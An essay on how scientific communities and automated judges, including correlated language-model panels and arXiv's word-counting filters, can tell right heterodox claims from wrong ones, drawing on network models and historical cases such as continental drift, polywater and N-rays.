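Developers would have a better chance with narrow questions. They could ask experts, before showing them the results, whether a trial assigned its patients at random or whether its totals add up. Even then, papers whose conclusions referees like would need as careful a check as papers whose conclusions they dislike. Otherwise the machine would learn what errors look like mainly from the disliked papers.

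## Models of when a slow consensus is reasonable

A field can drop a correct claim even when everyone in it reasons well, without the bias that Mahoney's referees showed. Researchers usually learn about a treatment or theory only while somebody is working on it. If an unlucky early result persuades them all to stop, nobody produces the later results that would have corrected it. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled this problem on a computer to study how closely scientists should follow one another's results.

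### Four doctors and two drugs

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) describes the simplest of these models. Doctors can treat a disease with an old drug that works half the time or a new one that in fact works slightly more often. They know only that the new drug is either better than the old one or worse by the same amount, and each starts with a random degree of belief that it is better. In each round, every doctor gives a batch of patients whichever drug seems better to them, then updates their belief by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. A run of the simulation ends when all the doctors are nearly certain that the new drug is better, or when they all use the old one, because then nobody is learning about the new one.

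An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the new drug works for 60 percent of patients, and the doctors know that its rate is either 60 or 40 percent. Each success multiplies the odds that it is the better drug by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Ann, Ben and Cara lean towards the new drug and give it to ten patients each, while Dev uses the old one. Ann and Ben each have five successes, which leaves the odds unchanged. Cara has three successes and seven failures, which divides the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5. A drug that works for 60 percent of patients does that badly in about one in 18 groups of ten.

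| | Belief in the new drug at the start | After round one, if everyone sees every result | After round one, if each sees only two neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% | 44% | 80% |
| Ben | 70% | 32% | 32% |
| Cara | 60% | 23% | 23% |
| Dev | 30% | 8% | 8% |

If everyone sees every result, all four now think the new drug is probably worse, so they use the old one. They already know the old drug's success rate, so no later result can change their minds. They have given up the better drug, although none of them made a mistake.

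In the last column, the doctors form a ring in the order of the table, with Dev next to Ann. Ann doesn't see Cara's batch, so she keeps using the new drug. If every later batch has the expected six successes, Ben returns to the new drug after round two because of Ann's results. Cara returns after round four because of Ben's, and Dev follows after round five. But the ring doesn't always help. If Ben had had the bad batch, both Ann and Cara would have seen it, and all four doctors would have ended up on the old drug.

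### Sparse networks and stubborn doctors

In Zollman's simulations, the old drug had a success rate of 50 percent and the new one 50.1 percent, with 1,000 patients in each batch. Groups connected in a ring settled on the better drug more often than groups in which everybody saw everyone's results, but they took longer.

Stubbornness can have the same effect. In a later version of the model, the strength of a doctor's opinion is expressed as a number of imagined past patients. Suppose a doctor expects the new drug to work 60 percent of the time. If that opinion is worth five patients, three successes in ten lower the estimate to 40 percent, and the doctor stops using the drug. If it is worth 100 patients, the estimate falls only to 57 percent, and the doctor keeps using it.

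When Zollman made the doctors' opinions strong enough, full sharing became the best arrangement, because the doctors then needed a lot of evidence to change their minds and so didn't give up early. Groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds. He concluded that a community needs disagreement that lasts for a while and then ends.

The danger in the model is that everyone stops pursuing a claim, not that most people don't accept it. A field can reasonably spend decades thinking a claim is probably wrong, provided a few people keep testing it, as du Toit and Holmes did with continental drift.

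### A narrow range

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many other settings. With six doctors and batches of 1,000, the ring's advantage was about two percentage points when the new drug worked 51 percent of the time, and effectively zero when it worked 53 percent of the time. The advantage also shrank as groups grew. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, the ring always found the better drug, and the fully connected group found it 99.12 percent of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the connected group took 20, a delay very few people would accept for a gain of less than one percentage point.

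So limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, with nearly equal options, few researchers and small studies. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that a community can't know in advance how close two options are, since that is what it is trying to find out. They recommend larger studies, more researchers, or a willingness to test the option that currently looks worse. Zollman and Erich Kummerfeld had already found that when researchers sometimes explore in this way, well-connected groups do better than sparsely connected ones.

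Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, now accepts that diversity matters little in easy problems and warns that some ways of preserving it can split a community into camps. Both sides still agree that temporary disagreement helps when the problem is hard. That seems the safest lesson from these models, and it does not require anyone to hide results from colleagues.

### Do ulcers fit the model?

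Zollman's historical example was Palmer's 1954 study, which on the usual account made researchers abandon the bacterial theory of ulcers. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether anyone was still working on that theory when Palmer published. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed them in any detail. By comparison, 145 contained the word "acid" or a word built from it.

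Researchers had other reasons to lose interest. Earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not repeat their results. Surgeons could treat ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls stomach acid, and wartime doctors increasingly blamed stress. The search covered only papers in English, and citation records from the period are too thin to measure Palmer's influence directly. Still, Palmer probably reassured researchers who had already lost interest. Radomski and colleagues add that other historical examples may be hard to find, because a widely publicized misleading result also attracts more critics, which usually leads to controversy.

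In the model, a bad batch of results is bad luck, and repeating the study would probably correct it, but anyone who repeated Palmer's study with the same stain would probably have missed the bacteria too. The two ulcer treatments also differed so much in effectiveness that even a poorly organised community would have noticed once somebody ran a trial like the Austrian one. The model therefore shows that a mistake of this kind is possible, but it doesn't explain the delay over ulcers.

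### Opinions that only look independent

People can also lose independence by listening to one another's verdicts. In a standard example Zollman describes, each person privately draws three marbles from a bag and then announces whether red or blue seems more common. Suppose you draw two blues and a red, but the three people before you have all said red. The first of them must have drawn at least two reds, which already cancels your evidence, so you say red too. Everyone after you reasons the same way, so a long row of identical answers may rest on one or two draws. In laboratory versions, groups waste information much as the theory predicts, although individuals don't reason exactly as it assumes.

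The number of experts who reject a claim can overstate the evidence against it if most of them relied on the others. Journals usually judge a paper separately, which has some value even when they judge it poorly. Many journals rejected Margulis's paper on complex cells before one published it. If every journal had used the same machine judge, resubmitting the paper would probably have led to another rejection.

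### Five judges and five copies

Zollman's model has no shared evaluator, so applying it to machine judges is an inference. To estimate the size of the problem, suppose a judge rejects 70 percent of correct heterodox claims and 90 percent of wrong ones, and an author can try five journals.

| | Five independent judges | Five copies of one judge |
|---|---|---|
| All five reject a right claim | 17% | 70% |
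| At least one accepts a wrong claim | 41% | 10% |

The first row compares 0.7⁵ with 0.7, and the second compares 1 − 0.9⁵ with 0.1. In the invented population of 10 right and 500 wrong heterodox claims, the independent journals would publish about 8 of the right claims and 205 of the wrong ones, while the copies would publish 3 and 50. Independence therefore gives right claims a much better chance of being published, but it also puts many more wrong papers in print. That trade-off may be worthwhile for deciding what to pursue, but publication by one of the five journals would be very weak grounds for accepting a claim.

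If the judges vote, copying has no such benefit. A majority of five independent judges, each right 80 percent of the time, is right 94 percent of the time, while five copies of one such judge are right 80 percent of the time.

The problem is more serious if funders all use one judge. If that judge wrongly rejects a line of research, nobody does the work that would expose the error, just as nobody tested the new drug once all four doctors had gone back to the old one.

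### Different companies, similar mistakes

Using judges from different companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice among the wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

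Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth roughly this many independent votes:

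*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Five judges count as five independent votes when *r*, the correlation between their errors, is 0, and as one vote when it is 1. Kohli found a correlation of 0.39, which makes five judges worth about 2 independent votes and nine worth 2.2. At that correlation, adding more judges can't raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The nine-judge panel was right 72 percent of the time, hardly better than its best member, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 percent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

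Some of these errors may be fair readings of ambiguous sentences. But on pairs where at least 80 percent of the people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes. Human panels were worth about four to six, assuming the people were interchangeable. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may differ, though Kim and colleagues' finding about accurate models gives little reason to expect more variety.

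Other measurements need more caution. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. Every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction when something unlikely happens, so these correlations are not necessarily worse than Kohli's result. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out more generally that models can agree more than chance predicts simply because questions vary in difficulty. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about each pair and found that it explained only about 7 percent of the panel's shortfall. That figure could be too low, because the sentences that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for models.

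The evidence closest to scientific judging comes from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. Human scores predicted acceptance better than AI scores did, but this doesn't show that they were more accurate, since human committees normally read the reviews before deciding. None of these studies measured errors on unorthodox claims that turned out to be right. The correlation could well be higher on such claims, because models trained on much the same text have learned the same majority opinion.

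### Keeping some disagreement

Variety among judges is useful, but a journal shouldn't replace a good judge with a bad one just to get it. Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who used language models to choose whom to interview, with each employer interviewing the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers had ranked people at random, almost everyone would have got an interview somewhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got none, and if all had used the same model, 75 percent would have got none. Yet in a related simulation of hiring, employers hired the best people by using the newest models, which were more accurate although their errors were more alike.

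But no single journal or funder has much reason to care about variety. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan: a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would. So somebody has to look at the system as a whole. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) suggests that funders support heterodox methods and independent replications, and that agencies track how varied their funded projects are.

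Rosenstock's advice to test the option that looks worse suggests a cheaper safeguard. Funders who share a machine judge could set aside a small part of their budget for a lottery among the proposals it rejects. If they funded 50 of these and other laboratories confirmed the results of five, they could estimate that roughly one in ten rejected proposals was good, which they could not learn from the proposals the judge approves.

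## Which features separated right claims from wrong ones at the time

A lottery gives each rejected proposal the same chance of funding. A judge could spend the money better if right claims tended to look different from wrong ones while they were still disputed. The five right and five wrong claims described earlier allow a rough test, provided the judge uses only what was known before the deciding evidence arrived.

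### Ten claims before the verdict

In the table, "outsider" means the main proponent trained in a different field from the people who judged the claim. "Sharper data" means the effect became clearer as measurements improved, and "doubters agreed" means people who had doubted the claim got the same result. "Narrow claim" means the proponents claimed no more than their evidence supported, or cut the claim back after criticism. In the last two rows, each "part" counts as half.

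| Claim and date | Outsider | No known mechanism | Conflict with theory | Independent lines agree | Sharper data | Doubters agreed | Risky prediction came true | Objections met with data | Narrow claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, end of 1931 | yes | part | yes | yes | part | no | part | yes | part |
| Childbed fever, end of 1850 | no | part | yes | part | part | part | yes | part | no |
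| Ulcers, end of 1988 | part | part | yes | yes | yes | part | yes | yes | yes |
| Prions, end of 1985 | no | yes | yes | yes | part | part | part | part | part |
| Quasicrystals, end of 1985 | no | part | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| N-rays, August 1904 | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | part | no |
| Polywater, end of 1969 | no | part | part | part | part | part | no | no | no |
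| Cold fusion, April 1989 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Water memory, June 1988 | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | part | no |
| Velikovsky, end of 1962 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | part | no | no |
| Right claims, out of 5 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong claims, out of 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

These totals are too weak to use as likelihood ratios because they come from only ten cases, all of them famous. The right claims are famous partly because good evidence eventually turned up, while the wrong ones fooled capable scientists or millions of readers and so probably look better than most wrong claims. Anyone who fills in the table today also knows which claims turned out to be right. Polywater gets only "part" for independent lines, but a chemist in 1969 who knew its reported density, viscosity, freezing point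 and infrared spectrum might well have written "yes".

A claim's score also depends on when it is judged. Drift would have scored lower in 1926, before du Toit published his comparison of the two continents and Holmes proposed his currents. Homeopathy's case weakened over time. University of Maryland lecture notes describe it as about as reasonable as its rivals when it began, because nobody then knew how small molecules were. Later estimates of their size showed that many standard remedies contain none of the active substance.

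### Outsiders, ridicule and missing mechanisms

Popular signs such as outsider status separate right claims from wrong ones poorly. Gradowski (2024), in *Fringe Theories*, reports that nearly all the successful fringe theories she studied came from people outside the field or outside any institution. One of her examples is Semmelweis, though he was an assistant in obstetrics and his claim was about obstetrics. Even if she is right about the successes, a judge would also need to know what share of the failed theories came from outsiders. Those failures include the theories of Velikovsky and the claim by Fleischmann and Pons, electrochemists who announced a discovery in nuclear physics.

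The table omits ridicule because the surviving record is too uneven to score. Supporters of continental drift were ridiculed a great deal, but so was Velikovsky, whose theory the astronomer Harlow Shapley called "the most arrant nonsense of my experience". N-rays and polywater were received fairly warmly by comparison. If scientists direct much of their mockery at claims that have already failed a test, that mockery adds no evidence beyond the test result.

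The wrong claims were a little more likely to lack a mechanism, but lacking one is a poor reason to dismiss a claim. According to the Maryland notes, the geologists who rejected drift had no verified mechanism for their own view either. Gradowski gives a clearer example. For about a century, zoologists dismissed the idea that birds can sense the Earth's magnetic field, partly because the field seemed too weak for any animal to detect. In 1966 Wolfgang Wiltschko and Fritz Merkel used electric coils to turn magnetic north around European robins, and the birds changed the direction they tried to migrate. The experiment established the effect but did not explain how the birds sensed the field.

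Conflict with theory was more common among the right claims than the wrong ones, since N-rays, which turned out not to exist, fitted what physicists expected after X-rays. Columbia University's *Toward a general theory of pathological science* uses quantum mechanics to show that scientists can come to accept a claim however bizarre it seems. It is more useful to ask exactly what a claim contradicts. Prions contradicted a common misreading of Crick's central dogma, and quasicrystals contradicted an assumption that crystallographers had added to a sound theorem. Cold fusion, however, contradicted measurements of how many neutrons fusion releases. A judge can distinguish these kinds of contradiction by writing out each step of the supposed conflict, though this takes knowledge of the field.

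### Checklists for cranks

Several people have tried to list the warning signs. Skepticblog's *Martin Gardner’s Signs of a Crank* (2010) includes working alone and believing that colleagues are conspiring against you. Gruenberger's *A Measure for Crackpots* (1962) has 13 items. Some concern the evidence, such as controlled experiments and whether others can verify the result, and others concern the person, such as humility, paranoia and the "Fulton non sequitur", presumably the argument that people laughed at Robert Fulton's steamboat too.

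The best-known list of warning signs is Baez's *The Crackpot Index*, which is humorous but has a serious use. It starts would-be revolutionaries in physics at −5 points and adds points for each bad sign. A word in capital letters adds 5 points, a favourable comparison of oneself with Einstein adds 10, and a claim that the scientific establishment is conspiring against one adds 40.

The index would do poorly on these ten claims. The polywater researchers wrote ordinary scientific papers, which would have scored close to zero for tone. Marshall, who reportedly called his opponents the "Acid Mafia", might have got 40 points for alleging a conspiracy. The index works better on unsolicited letters to physicists, but nearly all of those are wrong anyway. Two of its items concern evidence, giving 5 points for repeating a false statement after careful correction and 50 for making no concrete testable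 predictions. An author could quickly edit out most of the others, or have a language model do it.

### Langmuir in the dark room

The Nobel-winning chemist Irving Langmuir based his list on laboratory science. In 1929 Bergen Davis of Columbia University reported that alpha particles captured electrons only at certain voltages, which he and his colleague Barnes had found to within a hundredth of a volt. Barnes measured the effect by counting faint flashes on a screen in a dark room. During a visit, Langmuir whispered to an assistant to change the voltage without telling Barnes. In the last twelve readings Barnes was right about half the time, as he would have been by guessing, and he immediately blamed gas in the tube.

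Langmuir (1968), in *Pathological Science*, a transcript of a talk from 1953, gives six signs of what he called "the science of things that aren't so":

1. A barely detectable cause produces the effect, and a stronger cause doesn't make it larger.
2. The effect stays close to the limit of what anyone can detect.
3. Its discoverers claim great accuracy.
4. They offer fantastic theories contrary to experience.
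5. They answer criticism with excuses made up on the spot.
6. Supporters rise to about half of those involved, then fade away.

N-rays fit Langmuir's list very well. Blondlot reported that bricks left in the sun gave off the rays, but according to Langmuir ten bricks had no more effect than one. Blondlot also claimed to locate the rays to within a tenth of a millimetre after they had passed through slits two millimetres wide. But Langmuir drew his list partly from the N-ray case, so it isn't an independent test of the list.

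His list works less well on other claims. Water memory fits the first two signs closely. Polywater does not, since it was a visible, sticky liquid with a strong infrared spectrum, and neither does cold fusion, since Fleischmann and Pons reported substantial heat. The fourth sign would have counted against continental drift, prions and quasicrystals. The fifth would have counted against Semmelweis, who explained one outbreak by deciding that air could carry the harmful matter. No judge can use the sixth while a dispute is open, because it describes how the dispute ends.

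The first sign is the most useful because a judge can test it by varying the cause and seeing whether the effect changes. Animals given more dilute scrapie material fell ill later or not at all, as expected of a real cause. The second sign is weaker, since many real effects are small.

### The experiment nobody gets around to

In *Case Studies in Pathological Science*, Rousseau (1992) condenses Langmuir's six signs into two and adds a third, that the investigator never runs the experiment that could disprove the claim. He considers this third sign the most important. Rousseau was not a neutral observer, since he helped to refute polywater, but the sign he added fits the ten claims better than any of Langmuir's.

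Supporters of polywater said that its infrared spectrum came from vibrating hydrogen and oxygen atoms. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen, which vibrates more slowly, so polywater made from it should have had a different spectrum. Rousseau made some and the spectrum was identical, so it could not have come from the water. Deryagin had been warned earlier, when he gave 25 samples to another Soviet chemist, who found about as much fatty material in them as polywater. Deryagin replied that only those 25 were contaminated, and the analysis came out in an obscure journal. Shechtman, by contrast, tested the most likely ordinary explanation on the day he found his pattern.

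Scientists who were right differed from those who were wrong in how soon they tried to rule out a mundane explanation for their results. Bauer, in *‘Pathological Science’ is not Scientific Misconduct*, argues that the research practices behind N-rays, polywater and cold fusion were not clearly different from those of revolutionary science. He is right about much of what these scientists did, since people with correct ideas also speculate and persist.

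### Better signs and their exceptions

Agreement between independent lines of evidence best separates the right claims from the wrong ones among the ten. Both fossils and the scratches that glaciers left in South African rock supported continental drift, and a palaeontologist's mistake about the fossils could not have changed the scratches. Polywater's density, viscosity and spectrum also seemed to agree, but a single contaminant could alter all three. A judge should therefore count how many separate mistakes it would take to produce the evidence if the claim were wrong, which may be far fewer than the number of measurements.

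It takes time to see whether a result improves with better data. Quasicrystals score "no" for 1985 because nobody yet had large, well-ordered grains, and they would have scored "yes" two years later. A new claim should lose little credibility for lacking this feature, but it should lose a lot if the effect is still just as faint after years of better instruments.

Replication by doubters is valuable, but it can wrongly support a claim or wrongly count against one. Fred Allison, a physicist in Alabama, claimed in the late 1920s that a magnetic and optical method could detect tiny amounts of any element. Langmuir says that the Berkeley chemist G. N. Lewis bet his colleague Wendell Latimer ten dollars that there was nothing in it. Latimer learned the method, showed Lewis his results and won the bet. Latimer then published a detection of heavy hydrogen, but he could never repeat it. Allison had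 also passed a blind test, identifying all of the 20 or 30 solutions that colleagues had secretly labelled. He can't have managed that by luck, and Langmuir could not explain it, but the method still came to nothing. Negative results can be wrong too. Before 1966 researchers had repeatedly failed to show that magnets affected birds, just as Palmer had failed to find bacteria in the stomach.

Levine and Steinhardt's prediction of a detailed diffraction pattern was much riskier than Velikovsky's prediction that Venus would be hot. A judge also needs to know which predictions failed, and an author has little reason to list them.

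Answering objections with new data works in a similar way. A good answer comes from an experiment that could have supported the critic. Before *Nature* printed the water memory paper, its editors required Benveniste to have other laboratories repeat the work, and he did. That earned him a "part", but the repetition did not address the main worry, that the people counting the cells knew what was in each tube.

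Whether people narrow a claim is better evidence about them than about the claim. Semmelweis was right about handwashing, but he made his theory broader and harder to refute, and 14 years after the washing began he still insisted on a single cause. Davis and Barnes reported an effect that did not exist. They did not accept Langmuir's objections in 1929, but they withdrew their claim within about two years, reporting in 1931 that they could not reproduce the effect and that suggestion might have influenced the counts.

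### Do these signs add up to a definition?

The demarcation problem is the search for a rule that separates science from pseudoscience. In *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, Laudan (1983) argued that the problem was uninteresting and, judging by its history, intractable, and that people should stop using words like "pseudo-science". Massimo Pigliucci rejects this conclusion in a reply. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject says that work on the problem seems to have declined after Laudan's paper and has since revived. According to the encyclopedia's *Science and Pseudo-Science*, people agree much more about particular cases than about the general criteria.

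The table supports part of Laudan's case, because no column has "yes" for every right claim and "no" for every wrong one. It also suggests that demarcating science from pseudoscience would not help much here. N-rays, polywater and water memory all came from working scientists who published in scientific journals, so a rule against pseudoscience might exclude only Velikovsky. But a judge who uses Bayes' rule doesn't need a perfect criterion, because a feature that is only more common among right claims can still change the odds.

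### Fringe theories and premature ones

Gradowski's measure of how fringe a theory is does not depend on whether the theory is true. Part of it counts how many of seven norms the theory defies. The norms require acceptable evidence, consistency with established theory, a possible mechanism, coherence, simplicity, controlled experiments and a proponent with the right training. Continental drift defied at least three of them in 1931, because it conflicted with established theory, had no controlled experiments behind it and came from a meteorologist. N-rays seemed to defy only the mechanism norm in early 1904. On this count N-rays, the false claim, were less fringe than drift, which fits Gradowski's view that being fringe is not the same as being wrong.

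Gradowski also argues that scientists should tolerate fringe theories much more, because intolerance has delayed discoveries. Her examples, again all successes, include milky seas, glowing stretches of ocean that sailors reported 235 times between 1915 and 1993 and that satellite images confirmed in 2005. She accepts that most fringe theories seem to fail, but replies that failure proves little when hardly anyone will work on them. That is a fair answer for ideas that were never tested, but not for cold fusion, which laboratories around the world rushed to try.

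She defines tolerance as only letting people pursue a theory, which makes her argument stronger. The danger comes when someone acts on the theory. South Africa's government delayed HIV treatment because it took seriously the theory that HIV does not cause AIDS, and the delay led to more than 300,000 deaths, according to estimates.

In *Scientific Dissent*, Hook argues that scientists usually have good reasons, such as failed replications or conflict with well-supported theory, to reject premature claims, even the rare ones that turn out to be right. He takes the idea of a premature claim from Gunther Stent, meaning one that no simple series of logical steps can connect to accepted knowledge. Hook was answering an article by Bauer, who had written that scientists automatically dismiss minority views. In *A Response to Ernest Hook*, Bauer (2021) conceded that "routinely" might have been a better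 word than "automatically".

Hook is right about acceptance, since a claim that contradicts well-tested knowledge starts with low odds, but his own examples make a weaker case for ignoring such claims. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's team thought they had made elements heavier than uranium, and Ida Noddack suggested they had split uranium nuclei instead. Nobody had good enough evidence to accept this, but chemists could have looked for lighter elements among the products, which is how Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission four years later. In 1944 Oswald Avery's group reported that DNA could change the inherited traits of bacteria. Critics suspected that traces of protein caused the effect, although enzymes that destroy protein had not stopped it. Hook says that most geneticists ignored the result because they worked on higher organisms and could do little with it. That is an understandable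 reason not to pursue the result, but it isn't evidence that the result was wrong.

### From one in a thousand to one in two, or one in fifty

Suppose that 1,000 heterodox claims are right and a million are wrong, so the prior odds are 1 to 1,000. A judge looks for three features, each of which occurs in 60 percent of right claims and 6 percent of wrong ones. Each therefore has a likelihood ratio of 10. (All these numbers are invented.) If the features are independent, the posterior odds are:

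(1/1,000) × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1

A claim with all three features then has a 50 percent chance of being right.

Now suppose the features overlap among wrong claims, because one mistake can produce several of these features. Of the wrong claims with the first feature, 30 percent also have the second, and 60 percent of those with both have the third.

| Features present | Right claims | Wrong claims, features independent | Wrong claims, features overlapping |
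|---|---|---|---|
| First | 600 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| First and second | 360 | 3,600 | 18,000 |
| All three | 216 | 216 | 10,800 |

Each feature on its own still has a ratio of 10. But once the judge has seen the first, the second has a ratio of only 60 to 30, or 2, and the third has a ratio of 1:

(1/1,000) × 10 × 2 × 1 = 1/50

The claim now has about a 2 percent chance of being right. A judge who multiplied the three factors of ten would have put it at 50 percent. Neither figure is high enough to accept the claim, but even 2 percent could justify a cheap test if the claim is important.

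Fano and Macchia's condition for treating two lines of evidence as separate is that, if the claim were false, finding one would not make the other noticeably more likely. They treat the lines of evidence for drift as roughly independent, and their result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose that, once the judge knows the climate evidence, the fossils and the rocks are each only three times as likely under drift as without it, rather than nine times. The probability of drift then falls from 81 to 32 percent. One possible reason for such an overlap is that Wegener chose the examples in all three areas.

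### What a judge would have to see

Some of these features are visible in a paper, but most of the useful ones are not.

| Feature | What a judge must see | How an author could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider status and tone | The text and a short biography | Very easily, by editing the prose or adding a co-author |
| A mechanism | The text and the literature | Easily, with a plausible story |
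| No conflict with theory | The literature, checked step by step | Fairly easily, by leaving the conflict out |
| Independent lines of evidence | The literature, and raw data to find shared errors | Fairly easily, by counting the same evidence several times |
| Sharper data | Raw data from several dates | With some effort, by reporting only the best runs |
| Agreement from doubters | Other laboratories' reports or a new experiment | With difficulty, unless the "doubters" are friends |
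| Risky predictions | A dated list of every prediction, including failures | Easily if the author keeps the list, with difficulty if somebody else does |
| Objections met with data | The critics' papers, the replies and often the raw data | Fairly easily, by answering only weak objections |
| A narrow claim | Earlier and later versions of the text | Easily, by hedging everything |

Tone was a poor guide to which of the ten claims were right, and it is the easiest feature to observe and nearly the easiest to fake. Agreement from doubters is hard to fake, but a new claim rarely has it. To assess most other features, a judge who reads only the submission has to trust the author to report failed runs, awkward predictions and the best objections.

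Access to the literature would help with several of them. It would have led a judge of polywater to the analysis of the 25 samples, and a judge of Velikovsky to Wildt's earlier explanation of why Venus should be hot. Raw data would help further, though not always. Barnes recorded each count as lasting two minutes, but when Langmuir timed some of them with a stopwatch, they ran from one minute ten seconds to one minute fifty-five. The error was already in the notebook, so only someone in the room could have caught it. Davis presented the work to the National Academy of Sciences even after Langmuir had told him what happened, and his audience could not have learned about the stopwatch from the paper.

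A judge that can't visit a laboratory can still ask for a test that the author doesn't control. A doubter could code the samples and keep the key, and both sides could agree beforehand on what result would count against the claim. Allison's success in a blind test shows that one isn't enough, so a second laboratory should repeat the test with new samples. Agreeing to this is better evidence of an author's good faith than any tone, and the result will be evidence about the claim itself.

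## Automated judges already in use

Three kinds of machine judge already examine real papers. arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers that authors post before peer review), runs a classifier that counts words. Two big conferences have used language models to read submissions and comment on them or their reviews. Proof checkers check only the steps of a formal proof.

### Counting words at arXiv

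The physicist Paul Ginsparg founded arXiv in 1991. Volunteer moderators have less than a day to look at each new paper, which goes online unless a person or a program flags it. Nautilus reports that Ginsparg wrote a program to save the moderators time by sorting papers into subjects. *Automating the Horae* (Reyes-Galindo, 2016) gives Ginsparg's own account of how the program works.

The program applies Bayes' rule to the technical words in a paper. Suppose "superconductivity" appears in 30 percent of papers in one field and 1 percent of papers in another (invented figures). Finding the word multiplies the odds that a paper belongs to the first field rather than the second by 30. The program combines the ratios for all the technical words and picks the most likely field.

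Sometimes the program found no subject that fit a paper, and Ginsparg noticed that these papers tended to be fringe science. A paper that connects black holes to telepathy, for example, combines terms that no field uses together. He was surprised that a program for finding a paper's subject seemed to be detecting its quality.

A second filter counts only the most common words, such as "and" and "that", and ignores technical terms. It reduces each paper's word frequencies to a few numbers, which place the paper as a point on a map. Physics papers gather in one region and computer science papers in another, while some papers lie outside every group. Ginsparg called this result "The Holy Grail of Crackpot Filtering". According to him, scientists pick up a way of writing during their training, including how they use conjunctions, and people without that training don't reproduce it.

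A flagged paper goes to a moderator, who can publish it in the subject the author chose, move it to another subject, reject it, or put it in "general physics", which many physicists regard as a dumping ground for cranks. Moderators are supposed to accept a paper when in doubt. Between July 2014 and June 2015 they rejected just under 1 percent of physics submissions, and 302 papers ended up in general physics. These figures don't show how many of the excluded papers were right.

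Like Baez's crackpot index, the filter measures something close to tone and outsider status. Those traits did little to separate the correct claims from the incorrect ones among the ten famous cases. The filter works at arXiv because most outliers there are sweeping theories with almost no mathematics or experiment. The polywater papers would probably have passed. Wegener might have had more trouble, since he combined evidence from several fields, and Ginsparg says unusual combinations can trigger a flag.

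The filters may also reinforce their own decisions. Moderators see the subject classifier's results, and arXiv updates the filters partly based on what moderators decide. If moderators wrongly exclude one kind of paper, the filters may flag similar papers more often later. Reyes-Galindo raised this possibility but did not test how much the classifier's results influence moderators.

### Two students and a black hole

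In December 2015 Nicolas Gisin, a physicist at the University of Geneva, complained publicly about arXiv's treatment of two of his students. The students, who were not among the usual black hole researchers, had submitted a paper arguing that nothing can fall into a black hole. arXiv's system flagged it, and a moderator rejected it after several months. arXiv rejected their second paper so quickly that Gisin concluded the students were on a blacklist.

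Ginsparg denied that arXiv has a blacklist. He had not handled the case, but he read the students' work afterwards and thought it contained elementary errors. He wrote that moderators try to spare "ill-advised graduate students unnecessary embarrassment". The peer-reviewed journal *Physics Letters A* then published the first paper. arXiv normally admits a rejected paper once a journal has accepted it, but the students did not appeal and the paper never appeared there.

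Moderators at arXiv are supposed to reject a flagged paper only if a competent editor would not even send it to referees. An editor evidently did send this one, so the rejection looks like a mistake by arXiv's own standard, even if Gisin was wrong about the physics, which publication does not rule out.

### When anyone can sound like a physicist

Ginsparg now describes arXiv's screening as "career review", a quick check of whether the author knows the field's literature and methods. Singh (2025) recounts how Ginsparg and his son asked a language model how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, the model produced a professional-looking paper with figures and references. It also recommended registering at arXiv with a university email address, which arXiv treats as a sign of credibility.

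Fluent prose used to be useful evidence because it took years to learn. Ginsparg told Singh that a paper's abstract and individual paragraphs may now look reasonable, and that the gaps show only when someone follows the argument. arXiv's rejection rate has risen sharply since 2023, mostly because of new submitters. Ginsparg has been testing detectors for other traces, such as the density of the text and structures like those of bullet-point slides, but a better language model could presumably remove those too.

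On 31 October 2025 arXiv stopped posting review articles and position papers in computer science without proof that a journal or conference had accepted them after peer review. A year later it limited every submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a stopgap. arXiv had received 40,363 submissions that September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

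The first rule leaves the decision to human referees and the second limits how many papers an author can submit, so neither helps anyone judge whether a claim is right. Avasthi (2026) objects that moderators' time now determines how much science arXiv can publish, and that rejected papers count toward an author's limit. The objection is fair, although a limit of two papers a month is enough for most people who have one unpopular idea to present.

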